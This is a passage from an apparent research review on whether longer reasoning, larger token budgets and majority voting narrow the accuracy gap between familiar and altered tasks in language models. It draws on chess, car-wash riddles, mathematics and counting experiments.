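MemoReason may have found small changes partly because the effort setting has so little effect. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS model at the same three effort levels on six reasoning tasks. On arithmetic, traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort, and the differences on the other tasks were modest. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much a model may write, while its training determines how much it does write. Still, the significant changes in accuracy in MemoReason show that the setting had some effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

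Token budgets have the same weakness. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested four families of models on multiple-choice questions and found that raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 points. At the medium setting, the models used only 7 to 20 per cent of their budget, so a higher limit could hardly affect them. Switching from no reasoning to reasoning added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

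Asking for a length in the prompt is no more reliable. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Quadrupling the requested length produced only 1.7 times as much reasoning, and accuracy stayed flat. If a gap doesn't change between two budgets, readers need the token counts to tell whether longer reasoning failed to help or the model didn't reason for longer.

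The effect of more reasoning effort also varies between models, so a result for GPT-OSS-20B may not carry over to others. *CaveBench* (2026) raised the effort from low to high on 200 questions about physical mechanisms shown in images. Accuracy rose from 59.5 to 74.0 per cent for Sol, an OpenAI model, but fell from 15.5 to 8.0 per cent for Gemini. These models are among the newest to be tested at different effort levels, but the questions have no familiar counterparts, so the results can't be used to measure the gap between familiar and altered tasks.

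### Familiar and random chess positions

In chess, a higher effort setting did produce much more reasoning. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules of the game fixed and varied how familiar the positions were. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- Known positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
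- Near-known positions came from ten random legal moves by each side. They were absent from the database but still resembled an early stage of a game.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered over the board.

Each prompt described one position in standard chess notation and asked for the best move. Pleiss and colleagues scored the answers with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Stockfish estimates how good a position is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is how much worse it leaves the player than the best move would, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum, because they counted it as losing the game.

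They ran GPT-5 at minimal and moderate effort. The table shows its results at each.

| Positions | Legal moves, per cent | Average loss | Average loss, legal moves only | Tokens per position, moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 97.0 → 100.0 | 56 → 9 | 26 → 9 | 3,426 |
| Near-known | 79.0 → 100.0 | 441 → 70 | 292 → 70 | 11,800 |
| Random | 35.0 → 87.6 | 838 → 287 | 537 → 186 | 16,953 |

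GPT-5 gave each move in two notations, and the table's moves and losses come from the second. In the main analysis, which uses the first notation, moderate effort cut the average loss by 77 per cent on known positions, 85 per cent on near-known ones and 65 per cent on random ones.

Pleiss and colleagues measure the gap as the ratio of the average loss on random positions to the average loss on known positions. This ratio rose from about 16 at minimal effort to about 25 at moderate effort, but the difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287. The ratio could rise while the difference shrank because the loss on known positions was close to zero, and the same can happen with error rates.

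The penalty for illegal moves also distorts the ratio. At minimal effort, GPT-5 made illegal moves in about two thirds of the random positions, so its average loss there was near the cap. Counting only legal moves, the loss on random positions was about 20 times the loss on known ones at both settings. Even this comparison probably understates the benefit of reasoning, because the extra legal moves at moderate effort came from positions where GPT-5 had failed to find one at minimal effort, and those positions were probably harder.

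The share of legal moves is closer to the accuracy that other studies measure, and by this measure more reasoning narrowed the gap a great deal. The gap between known and random positions fell from 62.0 to 12.4 points, and the gap between known and near-known positions fell from 18.0 points to zero. GPT-5 had little room to improve on known positions, where 97 per cent of its moves were already legal, but that ceiling does not explain the rise from 35.0 to 87.6 per cent on random positions.

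The model still proposed illegal moves in more than 10 per cent of random positions, although it used about five times as many tokens on them as on known positions. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence of a failure to generalise. They argue that the rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should take longer over an unfamiliar board but not break the rules more often. They didn't test people on these positions.

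Most of the remaining illegal moves occur because the player to move is in check and must deal with the threat to the king, which rules out most other moves. This is the case in 54 per cent of the random positions but only 0.4 per cent of the known ones. At moderate effort, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9 per cent of the random positions with a check and in 0.9 per cent of those without one. In one random position, it proposed an illegal knight move at minimal effort that failed to address a check. At moderate effort, it responded to the check with a legal move, but that move gave up a winning position.

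Checks make a position harder as well as less familiar, so the remaining gap doesn't measure familiarity alone. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their three sets differ in several such ways, including the number of pieces and legal moves. But the player was also in check in 17 of the near-known positions, and GPT-5 played a legal move in all of them at moderate effort. At the error rate for random positions, it would probably have played three or four illegal moves. Seventeen positions are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the unusual arrangement of the pieces also contributes to the gap.

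Pleiss and colleagues also calculated the percentage reduction in loss per 1,000 tokens, which was 22.5 per cent on known positions, 7.2 per cent on near-known ones and 3.8 per cent on random ones. They infer that reasoning tokens act "primarily as amplifiers of memorization". The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The total percentage reductions were fairly similar across the three sets, so most of the difference comes from GPT-5 writing more about unfamiliar positions. In centipawns, the reduction per 1,000 tokens was larger on random positions (about 32) than on known ones (about 12). Because the study compared only two effort levels, all of these numbers are averages over whole traces and can't show what an additional 1,000 tokens would achieve.

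The study tested Claude and Gemini only at their lowest reasoning settings. For Claude Opus 4.6, a token limit inflated the gap. The model was told to return only a move and a short justification, but it often began to reason in its visible answer and reached the 1,024-token limit. This happened in 200 of the 500 random positions and in none of the known ones. Its illegal-move rate on random positions was 72.0 per cent, or 54.3 per cent excluding the cut-off answers.

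### Sweeps over several budgets

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested a much wider range of budgets, from 256 to 16,384 reasoning tokens. Their questions resemble a widely circulated online question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. They used 100 scenarios with such a hidden condition and paired each with a version that removes the condition but keeps the misleading cue. For example, if you were only meeting a friend at the car wash, you could walk.

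Li and colleagues measure how much higher accuracy is with the condition than without it. This only roughly measures the gap between a default and an altered task, because it isn't clear which version is more familiar. At 256 tokens, the difference was 85 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 for DeepSeek-R1, 65 for Gemini 3 Pro and 57 for GPT-5.4. Each model's difference varied by no more than 5 points across all four budgets.

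The models had learned to look for a hidden condition and then applied it where it no longer held. At the smallest budget, they got at most 22 per cent of the questions right once the condition was removed. Their reasoning usually mentioned the condition, and when the answer did depend on it, traces that mentioned it were much more likely to lead to a correct answer. Models made a similar mistake on altered riddles, where they looked for a trick and gave a clever answer to a plain question. A larger budget lets the model justify such an answer at greater length without giving it a new reason to doubt the answer.

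Without the thinking mode, the difference had been much smaller, from 3 points for GPT-5.4 to 28 for Claude. It grew by more than 50 points with thinking on, but it is doubtful that reasoning caused this increase. DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons before every answer, so its baseline should already have included reasoning, yet its difference rose from 9 to 66 points. Something else, such as the prompt, may also have changed. The comparison between budgets avoids this problem, and there longer reasoning changed almost nothing, though the models may have left much of the larger budgets unused.

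*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini under different output token limits on small programs, written in a standard form and in an alternate form that runs against normal expectations. Each setting covered 1,681 programs, one for every pair of whole numbers from −20 to 20. GPT-5 used more tokens on the alternate form, and raising the limit didn't make it as accurate there as on the standard form. GPT-5-mini didn't improve with a higher limit.

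At the tightest limits, GPT-5 couldn't solve even the standard programs, so some of its errors there were probably unfinished answers. The shortfall that remained at generous limits is better evidence that extra tokens don't close the gap. This shortfall also differs from the chess result, where GPT-5 nearly stopped making illegal moves outside check. GPT-5 already knew the fixed rules of chess, and extra reasoning could help it apply them, but the alternate programs conflict with what it had learned to expect.

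Prompting a model to reason can also help less when the right answer conflicts with intuition. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of policies. In one case, based on a well-known experiment, fining parents who collected their children late from day care made lateness more common. Step-by-step prompting multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on intuitive cases but by only 4.8 on counter-intuitive ones, widening the gap between them by 1.28 in log-odds. The two groups contain different cases, not two versions of the same case. How often researchers had cited a result made no significant difference to accuracy, so the difficulty seems to come from the conflict with intuition rather than from unfamiliarity with the result.

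Reasoning did help with altered stories about what people believe. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested Claude with and without thinking on modified versions of such tasks, with prompts meant to distract a model from the right line of reasoning. Claude did significantly better with thinking on. If it already solved nearly all the original stories without thinking, the gap between original and altered stories must have narrowed, since the originals left little room for improvement. Writing out the steps is a natural way to keep track of who saw or heard what, which these tasks require.

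### Questions that need more steps

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, varied the number of steps needed to answer questions about two versions of a football database. One version contained real information. In the other, they changed facts such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship but kept the tables and the links between them. The correct answer always followed from the tables in the prompt.

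They wrote 214 pairs of questions at three levels. First-level questions require looking up an entry in one table. Second-level questions require following links between tables, for example from a player to his country of citizenship and then to its capital. The third level adds operations such as sorting transfers by date or counting records. GPT-5.4-Mini answered every first-level question correctly with both databases. The gap between its scores with the two databases was 10.1 points at the second level and 18.9 points at the third.

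Wang and Liu's results only partly support their conclusion that models fall back on familiar knowledge more often as the reasoning gets harder. Seven of the ten models had a larger gap at the second level than at the first, but only GPT-5.4-Mini's gap grew again at the third. Qwen3.5-9B's gap rose from 1.6 to 20.3 points, then fell to 10.8. GPT-5.4-Mini's increase at the third level was in percentage points only. Its gap in log-odds fell from 1.21 to 0.88, while its accuracy with the real database fell from 94.9 to 77.0 per cent.

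The third level may also depend less on the altered facts. Many of its questions use transfer records, which Wang and Liu left unchanged, so a model could recall some real-world facts and still reach the right answer. When they read the explanations for answers that had changed, they found that many relied on real-world knowledge instead of the table.

Their experiment didn't vary the reasoning effort, and the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. It therefore identifies questions where longer reasoning might narrow the gap, but doesn't test whether it does. Running the same questions at several effort levels and counting how many wrong answers match the real database would help separate slips, such as misreading a row, from answers that start from the wrong fact, such as a remembered capital.

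## Repeated sampling and majority voting

A model can answer the same question several times instead of reasoning for longer once. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed what is now the usual way to combine the answers. The model writes *m* separate chains of reasoning, choosing words with some randomness so that the chains differ, and the most common final answer becomes the model's answer. This is the *a* that maximises Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*), where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the final answer of sample *i* and 1(…) equals 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't.

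With 40 samples per question, majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that this works because many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to end at the same wrong answer. That assumption fails when a model recites the familiar solution to an altered problem, because the recited solution leads to the same wrong answer every time.

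Another way to score repeated samples is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In practice, researchers draw a larger number of samples, *N*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *N* are all wrong. If 2 of 16 samples are correct, for example, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45 per cent. The reported figure is the average over all the problems.

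### Fifteen votes on two variants

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers and that a model gets the default variant right 80 per cent of the time. It gets the altered variant right 40 per cent of the time, and its wrong answer there is always the recited one. With 15 independent samples, the vote is correct if at least eight of them are:

P(correct) = Σ<sub>*j*=8</sub><sup>15</sup> C(15, *j*) *p*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>15−*j*</sup>.

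Accuracy under majority voting comes to 99.6 per cent on the default variant and 21 per cent on the altered one. The gap grows from 40 points to 78 because voting amplifies the more common answer, which on the altered variant is the recited one.

The same samples show no gap when measured by pass@15: at least one of the 15 answers is correct almost every time on the default variant and 99.95 per cent of the time on the altered one. But this helps only someone who can recognise the correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a riddle usually can't, but a programmer who can run each candidate program on test cases can, which makes pass@10 a realistic measure for the ThonPy programs of 2023.

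Checking the answers can also do harm. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates "rescues", in which a check replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, from "regressions", in which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. On competition mathematics, checks that ran programs improved accuracy by similar amounts at different settings but caused different numbers of regressions. On an altered task, a checker that applies the usual rule would cause regressions.

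Voting would help on the altered variant if the model were right 60 per cent of the time there. The gap would still grow at first, from 20 points to 26 with five votes, before falling to 21 with 15 and about 7 with 51. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) calls a question easy if the correct answer is the most probable one and hard if some wrong answer is more probable. As the number of votes grows, accuracy tends to 100 per cent on easy questions and to zero on hard ones. Accuracy on a test that mixes the two can therefore rise with the first few votes and then fall, as Chen and colleagues observed with GPT-3.5 on several sets of multiple-choice questions.

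Average accuracy can hide these opposite effects. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6 per cent of the questions for the Qwen model and 65.7 per cent for the Llama model. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because voting made a correct answer much more likely on a few questions.

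### Whether the mistakes coincide

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. Suppose the model is right 40 per cent of the time on the altered variant, and its errors are slips spread evenly over six wrong answers. The correct answer then wins a 15-sample vote about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent if every error gave the same wrong answer. Voting should therefore help when errors are scattered slips and hurt when wrong starts repeatedly lead to the same answer. A model's accuracy on single samples doesn't show which will happen.

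Errors on famous puzzles do seem to coincide. Malek and colleagues note that when o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got a trivial version wrong, they usually gave the original puzzle's answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) found a milder form of this in mathematics problems rewritten to ask for a different quantity. Models sometimes gave the original answer, more often on older problem sets, which have had longer to spread into training data. In one case, a model worked out the correct answer, −1, but then reasoned its way back to the original answer, 20.

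Other altered mathematics problems produce more varied mistakes. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues tested 18 models on their harder alterations and found that between 3 and 16 per cent of wrong answers, depending on the model, matched the original problem's answer. The share was highest for two reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini, and for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. This count misses errors where a model applies the original method but reaches a new wrong answer. Huang and colleagues also read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40 per cent of them to memorisation.

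They also ran two of the altered problems 20 times each. The first asks for only the smallest whole number that solves an equation, while the original asked for all of them. o1-mini answered correctly in 15 runs and listed every solution in the other five. The second concerns ten people at a round table, three of whom give presentations in a set order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of the runs, and about three of its ten mistakes repeated the reasoning from the original problem. A majority vote would very probably fix the first problem and perhaps the second, so a model can recite the original solution in some samples without that answer winning. But they chose these two examples to illustrate errors, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens.

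Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to be identical. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with the reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight samples for each question in five ordinary mathematics and science tests. For both models on all five tests, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one mathematics set, the probability rose from 38 to 51 per cent. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only questions that both modes often got wrong.

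That did little harm to voting overall, because reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37 to 14 per cent. In both modes, voting captured about a quarter of the improvement still available on the mathematics set. But if reasoning leaves a model below half on many altered tasks, as it did for o1 on RoR-Bench, more uniform mistakes could make voting less useful there than on the originals. Althoubi didn't test altered tasks.

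### Correlated votes and varied prompts

The calculations above treat the samples as independent. For a single question that is correct, since the model draws each answer afresh with the same probabilities. Across a set of questions, though, errors go together: a model that fails once on a question is likely to fail on it again. If ρ is the average correlation between whether one sample is correct and whether another is, *N* votes are worth only

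*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies. It can't show whether the majority will be right.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, used it to motivate an experiment in a mathematics competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. (The 0.3 is an illustration, not a measurement.) If the samples share their mistakes because they share a prompt, different prompts might lead to different mistakes. The system ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B eight times on each problem and took a vote weighted towards confident answers. Besides the standard prompt, it used three others: one for trying small cases first, one for working backwards, and one for classifying the problem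 before solving it.

| Prompts for the eight samples | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt only (mean of 21 runs) | 39.3 |
| Five standard, one of each other kind | 40 |
| Three standard, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each kind | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Backwards only | 39 |
| Classify only | 36 |

Varying the prompts made no clear difference. Nitarach concludes that more diversity gives worse results, but the three prompt mixtures were run only once each and scored 40, 40 and 38, all within the standard prompt's range of 34 to 42 (standard deviation 1.7). A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, 38 and 34 in three runs.

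Nitarach's explanation is that the samples' errors were already uncorrelated, so varied prompts had nothing to improve. But the evidence for this is an artefact of estimating ρ separately for each problem, with that problem's own share of correct votes as the expected accuracy. This method always gives −1/(*N* − 1), whatever the model's answers. The paper's values of −0.5 for three samples, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen match this formula, so how correlated the errors were remains unknown.

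The correct answer was often among the samples even when it lost the vote. The competition's organisers estimated that GPT-OSS-120B would solve about 45.5 of the private problems at pass@20 and 49 at pass@100. The average voting run solved about six fewer problems than the pass@20 estimate, and the best run solved 3.5 fewer. Nitarach calls this difference "selection loss", though some of it arises because the voting runs used eight samples rather than 20.

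Taking more samples can also leave less time for each one. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved 31 problems on average with eight samples but only 26 with 32 samples, because the five-hour limit shortened every attempt. The problems were all new to the models and had no familiar counterparts, so the competition tests ways of varying the samples but doesn't measure the gap between familiar and altered tasks. On an altered task, prompts that draw attention to the changed condition might help more than prompts that suggest different mathematical strategies, since o1 did better on RoR-Bench's altered problems when told that they contained no typos.

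### Questions recited every time

Both methods fail on a question if the model recites a memorized answer in every sample. The vote is then unanimous and wrong, and pass@*k* is zero for every *k*. The table compares three invented sets of altered questions. A single sample is right 40 per cent of the time on each set, compared with 80 per cent on the default variant. On the default variant, majority voting over 15 samples is right 99.6 per cent of the time, and pass@15 is almost 100 per cent.

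| Altered questions | 15 votes, per cent | Gap with 15 votes | pass@15, per cent | Gap in pass@15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 40% of the time, one shared wrong answer | 21 | 78 | 100 | 0 |
| Each right 40% of the time, errors spread over six answers | 86 | 13 | 100 | 0 |
| Half right 80% of the time, half always recited | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the last set, ρ is 0.67, so the 15 votes are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The gap grows from 40 to 50 points by either measure, because repeated sampling corrects nearly all errors except those on the recited questions. Single-sample accuracy alone can't distinguish these three cases, although the benefit of more samples is very different in each.

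In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind in ordinary science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer as the first. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Fifteen identical mistakes don't prove that a model can never answer correctly, because a model that gets a question right 5 per cent of the time will still give 15 wrong answers in a row 46 per cent of the time.

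A second model can sometimes help when one model consistently makes the same error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Combining samples from both models might therefore help with obscure facts. It is less promising for recited puzzles, because every model has learned the famous ones. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all gave the same familiar answer to the puzzle in which the ants walk clockwise.

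### Sampling on original and changed problems

The most extensive sampling on several versions of the same problems comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*. They took 100 competition mathematics problems and tested three families of models at successive stages of training. Each problem appeared in four classes:

- The original wording, with 48 samples.
- Three English paraphrases, with 16 samples each. The answer stays the same.
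- Three versions with the numbers rearranged, with 16 samples each. The method stays the same but the required answer changes.
- Translations into Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Urdu and Swahili, with 16 samples each. The answer stays the same.

Of the four classes of alteration, only rearranging the numbers changes the required answer, and none changes a rule or calls for a different method. All four are much milder than base-9 addition or swapped operators.

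The first stage in the table is the base model, before any training on worked solutions. The distilled model was trained for three passes on solutions mostly written by a stronger model. The released model is the developer's finished version. For Qwen3, its training included imitating a larger model's judgements of the smaller model's attempts, and for DeepSeek-Math, it included reinforcement learning. The last two columns show consistency, where a paraphrase counts as solved if at least one of its 16 samples was correct. All figures are percentages of the 100 problems.

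| Model and stage | Original, pass@1 | Original, pass@16 | Original, pass@48 | Paraphrases and new numbers together, pass@96 | At least one paraphrase solved | All three paraphrases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.5 | 39 | 49 | 62 | 53 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled | 38.7 | 67 | 76 | 82 | 75 | 58 |
| Qwen3-4B, released | 68.4 | 87 | 90 | 93 | 89 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 12.8 | 44 | 50 | 66 | 55 | 33 |
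| Qwen3-8B, distilled | 46.5 | 77 | 82 | 87 | 81 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B, released | 69.6 | 89 | 90 | 94 | 90 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, base | 1.1 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 22 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, distilled | 7.4 | 35 | 48 | 54 | 46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, released | 9.7 | 29 | 41 | 51 | 45 | 20 |

Training made Qwen3 much more consistent across paraphrases. Among the problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one paraphrase, the share it failed in another fell from 51 per cent for the base model to 6 per cent for the released one. Much of this follows from higher accuracy. If a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of samples whatever the wording, then with 16 samples per paraphrase it will solve at least one of three paraphrases 91 per cent of the time, but all three only 18 per cent of the time. As a control, Li and colleagues split the 48 samples of the original wording into three batches of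 16. Consistency across these batches also rose with training, as did consistency for the rearranged numbers.

The pooled column doesn't show the gap for changed numbers. A problem counts as solved if any of 96 attempts succeeds, so a model that solves the paraphrases gets full credit even if it fails every version with new numbers. The pooled score is also based on twice the largest number of attempts used for the original wording, which probably explains why it is higher in every row.

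Li and colleagues report separate scores for the translations, so the gap at one sample can be compared with the gap at 16. The table uses the average of the five languages.

| Model and stage | English / translated, pass@1 | Gap | English / translated, pass@16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, distilled | 37.3 / 29.7 | 7.6 | 69 / 60.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, released | 69.2 / 58.7 | 10.5 | 88 / 78.2 | 9.8 |
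| Qwen3-8B, distilled | 47.2 / 33.9 | 13.3 | 78 / 65.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, released | 69.3 / 62.2 | 7.1 | 90 / 82.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, distilled | 7.4 / 3.2 | 4.2 | 35 / 21.2 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, released | 10.0 / 4.8 | 5.2 | 30 / 19.8 | 10.2 |

Taking 16 samples raised every score but barely changed the gap for Qwen3, and the gap widened for DeepSeek-Math, from a very low start. Swahili accounts for much of the difference. The released Qwen3-4B scored 38 points lower in Swahili than in English with one sample, and 35 points lower with 16. Reading Swahili badly is a different problem from reciting memorized answers, so these results are evidence about changes of language, but only weak evidence about changes of rule.

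The released DeepSeek-Math was more accurate than the distilled version on single samples but solved fewer original problems with 48 samples. This may reflect the narrower coverage of some reasoning models, though the difference at 48 samples could be due to chance.

Studies that alter the task itself offer much less evidence. The clearest case is Wu and colleagues' programs, where the gap between Python and ThonPy narrowed at pass@10. Huang and colleagues calculated pass@*k* and majority votes on their altered mathematics problems, with up to 64 samples for two small models and eight for o1-mini, but they didn't analyse whether the gap to the originals changed. Whether voting narrows or widens the gap when a rule or condition changes is therefore largely untested.

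Testing majority voting may not require new samples. Yan and colleagues collected five answers from each model to every problem, and Fascendini and colleagues collected ten, but both reported only average accuracy. Tallying those answers would show how often the recited answer is the most common one and how many questions no sample gets right.

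## Experiments in which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model that keeps reasoning can replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas drawing more samples leaves each answer unchanged. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling in test-time compute" when accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. The name comes from "inverse scaling", an older term for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily widen the gap between familiar and altered tasks, since accuracy on both may fall together.

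### Curves that rise and then fall

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy even on standard mathematics tests. *Does Thinking More always Help?* tested three small models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces. On school mathematics problems, the smallest model normally used about 385 tokens per problem and got 82.2 per cent of them right. When the researchers added "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, its accuracy rose to 87.3 per cent at an average of 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at 15,980.

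The paper explains both halves of the curve by the spread of the model's answers. After each "Wait", the researchers sampled several final answers and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they scatter. Between 385 and 6,136 tokens, the entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79. A simple calculation shows how spread could first help and then hurt. Suppose that answers lie along a line and that the model's answers form a bell curve with variance σ², centred at a distance *d* from the correct one. If the reward for an answer also follows a bell curve, with variance 1 and a peak of 1 at the correct answer, the average reward is

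e<sup>−*d*²/(2*s*²)</sup> / *s*, where *s*² = 1 + σ².

If the typical answer is far from the correct one, a wider spread of answers at first raises the average reward, because some answers land near the correct one by chance. The average reward peaks when the spread, *s*, equals the typical answer's distance from the correct one, *d*, and then falls as the answers scatter too far. If the typical answer is already correct, any extra spread lowers the reward.

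The early gain from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent is an improvement for anyone who needs the answer, so the claim that it is an illusion, because the model has only become more random, goes too far. Mathematical answers also don't lie along a line where a near miss earns partial credit. The entropy measurements show that answers become more scattered as accuracy falls, but something else, such as the model losing track of its work, could cause both.

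If the account were right, very long reasoning would narrow the gap mostly by making the model worse at the familiar task. Suppose the model's typical answer is correct on the default variant (*d* = 0) and far off on the altered one (*d* = 3). As σ² grows from 0.25 to 8, the average reward falls from 0.89 to 0.33 on the default variant and rises from 0.02 to 0.20 on the altered one, so the gap shrinks from 0.87 to 0.13.

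The method of controlling length can also make accuracy rise and then fall. The researchers shortened traces by cutting the reasoning off, so the model had to answer from unfinished work. Raising the limit then improves accuracy because more traces reach their end. They lengthened traces by adding "Wait", which can make a model doubt a correct answer. Together, these methods could produce a curve that peaks near the model's usual length even if reasoning longer without being prompted to did no harm. They don't fully explain the smallest model's results, because its accuracy peaked at almost three times its usual length.

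Accuracy did not fall when the researchers divided the same number of tokens among independent traces and took a majority vote. With about 16,000 tokens, the smallest model scored about 10 points above its usual accuracy this way, but 12 points below it with one long trace. The drop therefore came from prolonging a single trace, not from the amount of computation.

Whether such a fall in accuracy widens the gap depends on how often extra reasoning makes right answers wrong and how often it corrects wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra round of reasoning makes 5 per cent of the right answers wrong and corrects 10 per cent of the wrong ones, on both variants. After five rounds, default accuracy falls from 90 to 77 per cent, altered accuracy rises from 50 to 59 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 18. But if each round makes 15 per cent of the right answers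 wrong on the altered variant and corrects only 5 per cent of the wrong ones, altered accuracy falls to 33 per cent and the gap grows to 44 points. Default accuracy falls by the same amount in both cases, so an ordinary benchmark can't show whether the gap shrinks or grows.

Both variants can also decline equally, as when GPT-OSS-20B lost about 1.6 points on factual and fictitious documents alike at high effort.

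### Counting to two

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) made easy questions misleading to find tasks on which longer reasoning does harm. Each counting question names two things, such as an apple and an orange, then gives one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many things there are. The answer is always 2. The distractors are mathematical statements in 2,500 of the questions and snippets of Python code in another 2,500.

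The experiments covered nine reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In one set of experiments, the Claude and open models were given reasoning budgets from zero to 16,384 tokens, with an instruction in capital letters to use the whole budget. The OpenAI models ran at low, medium and high effort because their reasoning can't be switched off. Larger requests produced longer reasoning traces, though not in proportion.

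In the other set, the prompt didn't mention length. Each model answered every question five times, and Gema and colleagues ranked the five answers by the length of their reasoning. They then compared accuracy across the five ranks. Each rank includes every question once, so answers with longer reasoning can't score worse merely because they belong to harder questions.

But ranking can't show that length causes the errors. A model may write a long trace because it has already made a mistake and is struggling with the consequences. Requesting a budget avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the length, but telling a model to use thousands of tokens may itself suggest that an easy question is hard. So Gema and colleagues also tried telling the models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still lost accuracy with longer reasoning on the questions with mathematical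 distractors.

The table summarises how results changed as reasoning got longer, including two other tasks in the study, predicting grades and solving logic grids.

| Task | Requested budgets | Natural variation in length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Claude models fall; o3 and o3-mini stay near 100 per cent; o4-mini, Qwen3 and QwQ improve; R1 shows no clear trend | o3 and o3-mini stay near 100 per cent; the other seven fall |
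| Counting, Python distractors | Claude models fall; OpenAI models improve; open models show no consistent trend | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fall; the others show little or no clear trend |
| Predicting grades without examples | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 get worse; Qwen3 improves; the others show no clear trend | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini get worse; the others show little or no clear trend |
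| Logic grids | Claude models and o3-mini improve; the others show no clear trend | All nine fall |

With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer. With Python distractors, it fell to about 80 per cent under requested reasoning budgets. o3's accuracy varied less on the mathematical version, but its reasoning traces were shorter than those of Opus 4 or R1, so the experiment tested it less severely. On the Python version, o3's accuracy started lower but rose with more reasoning.

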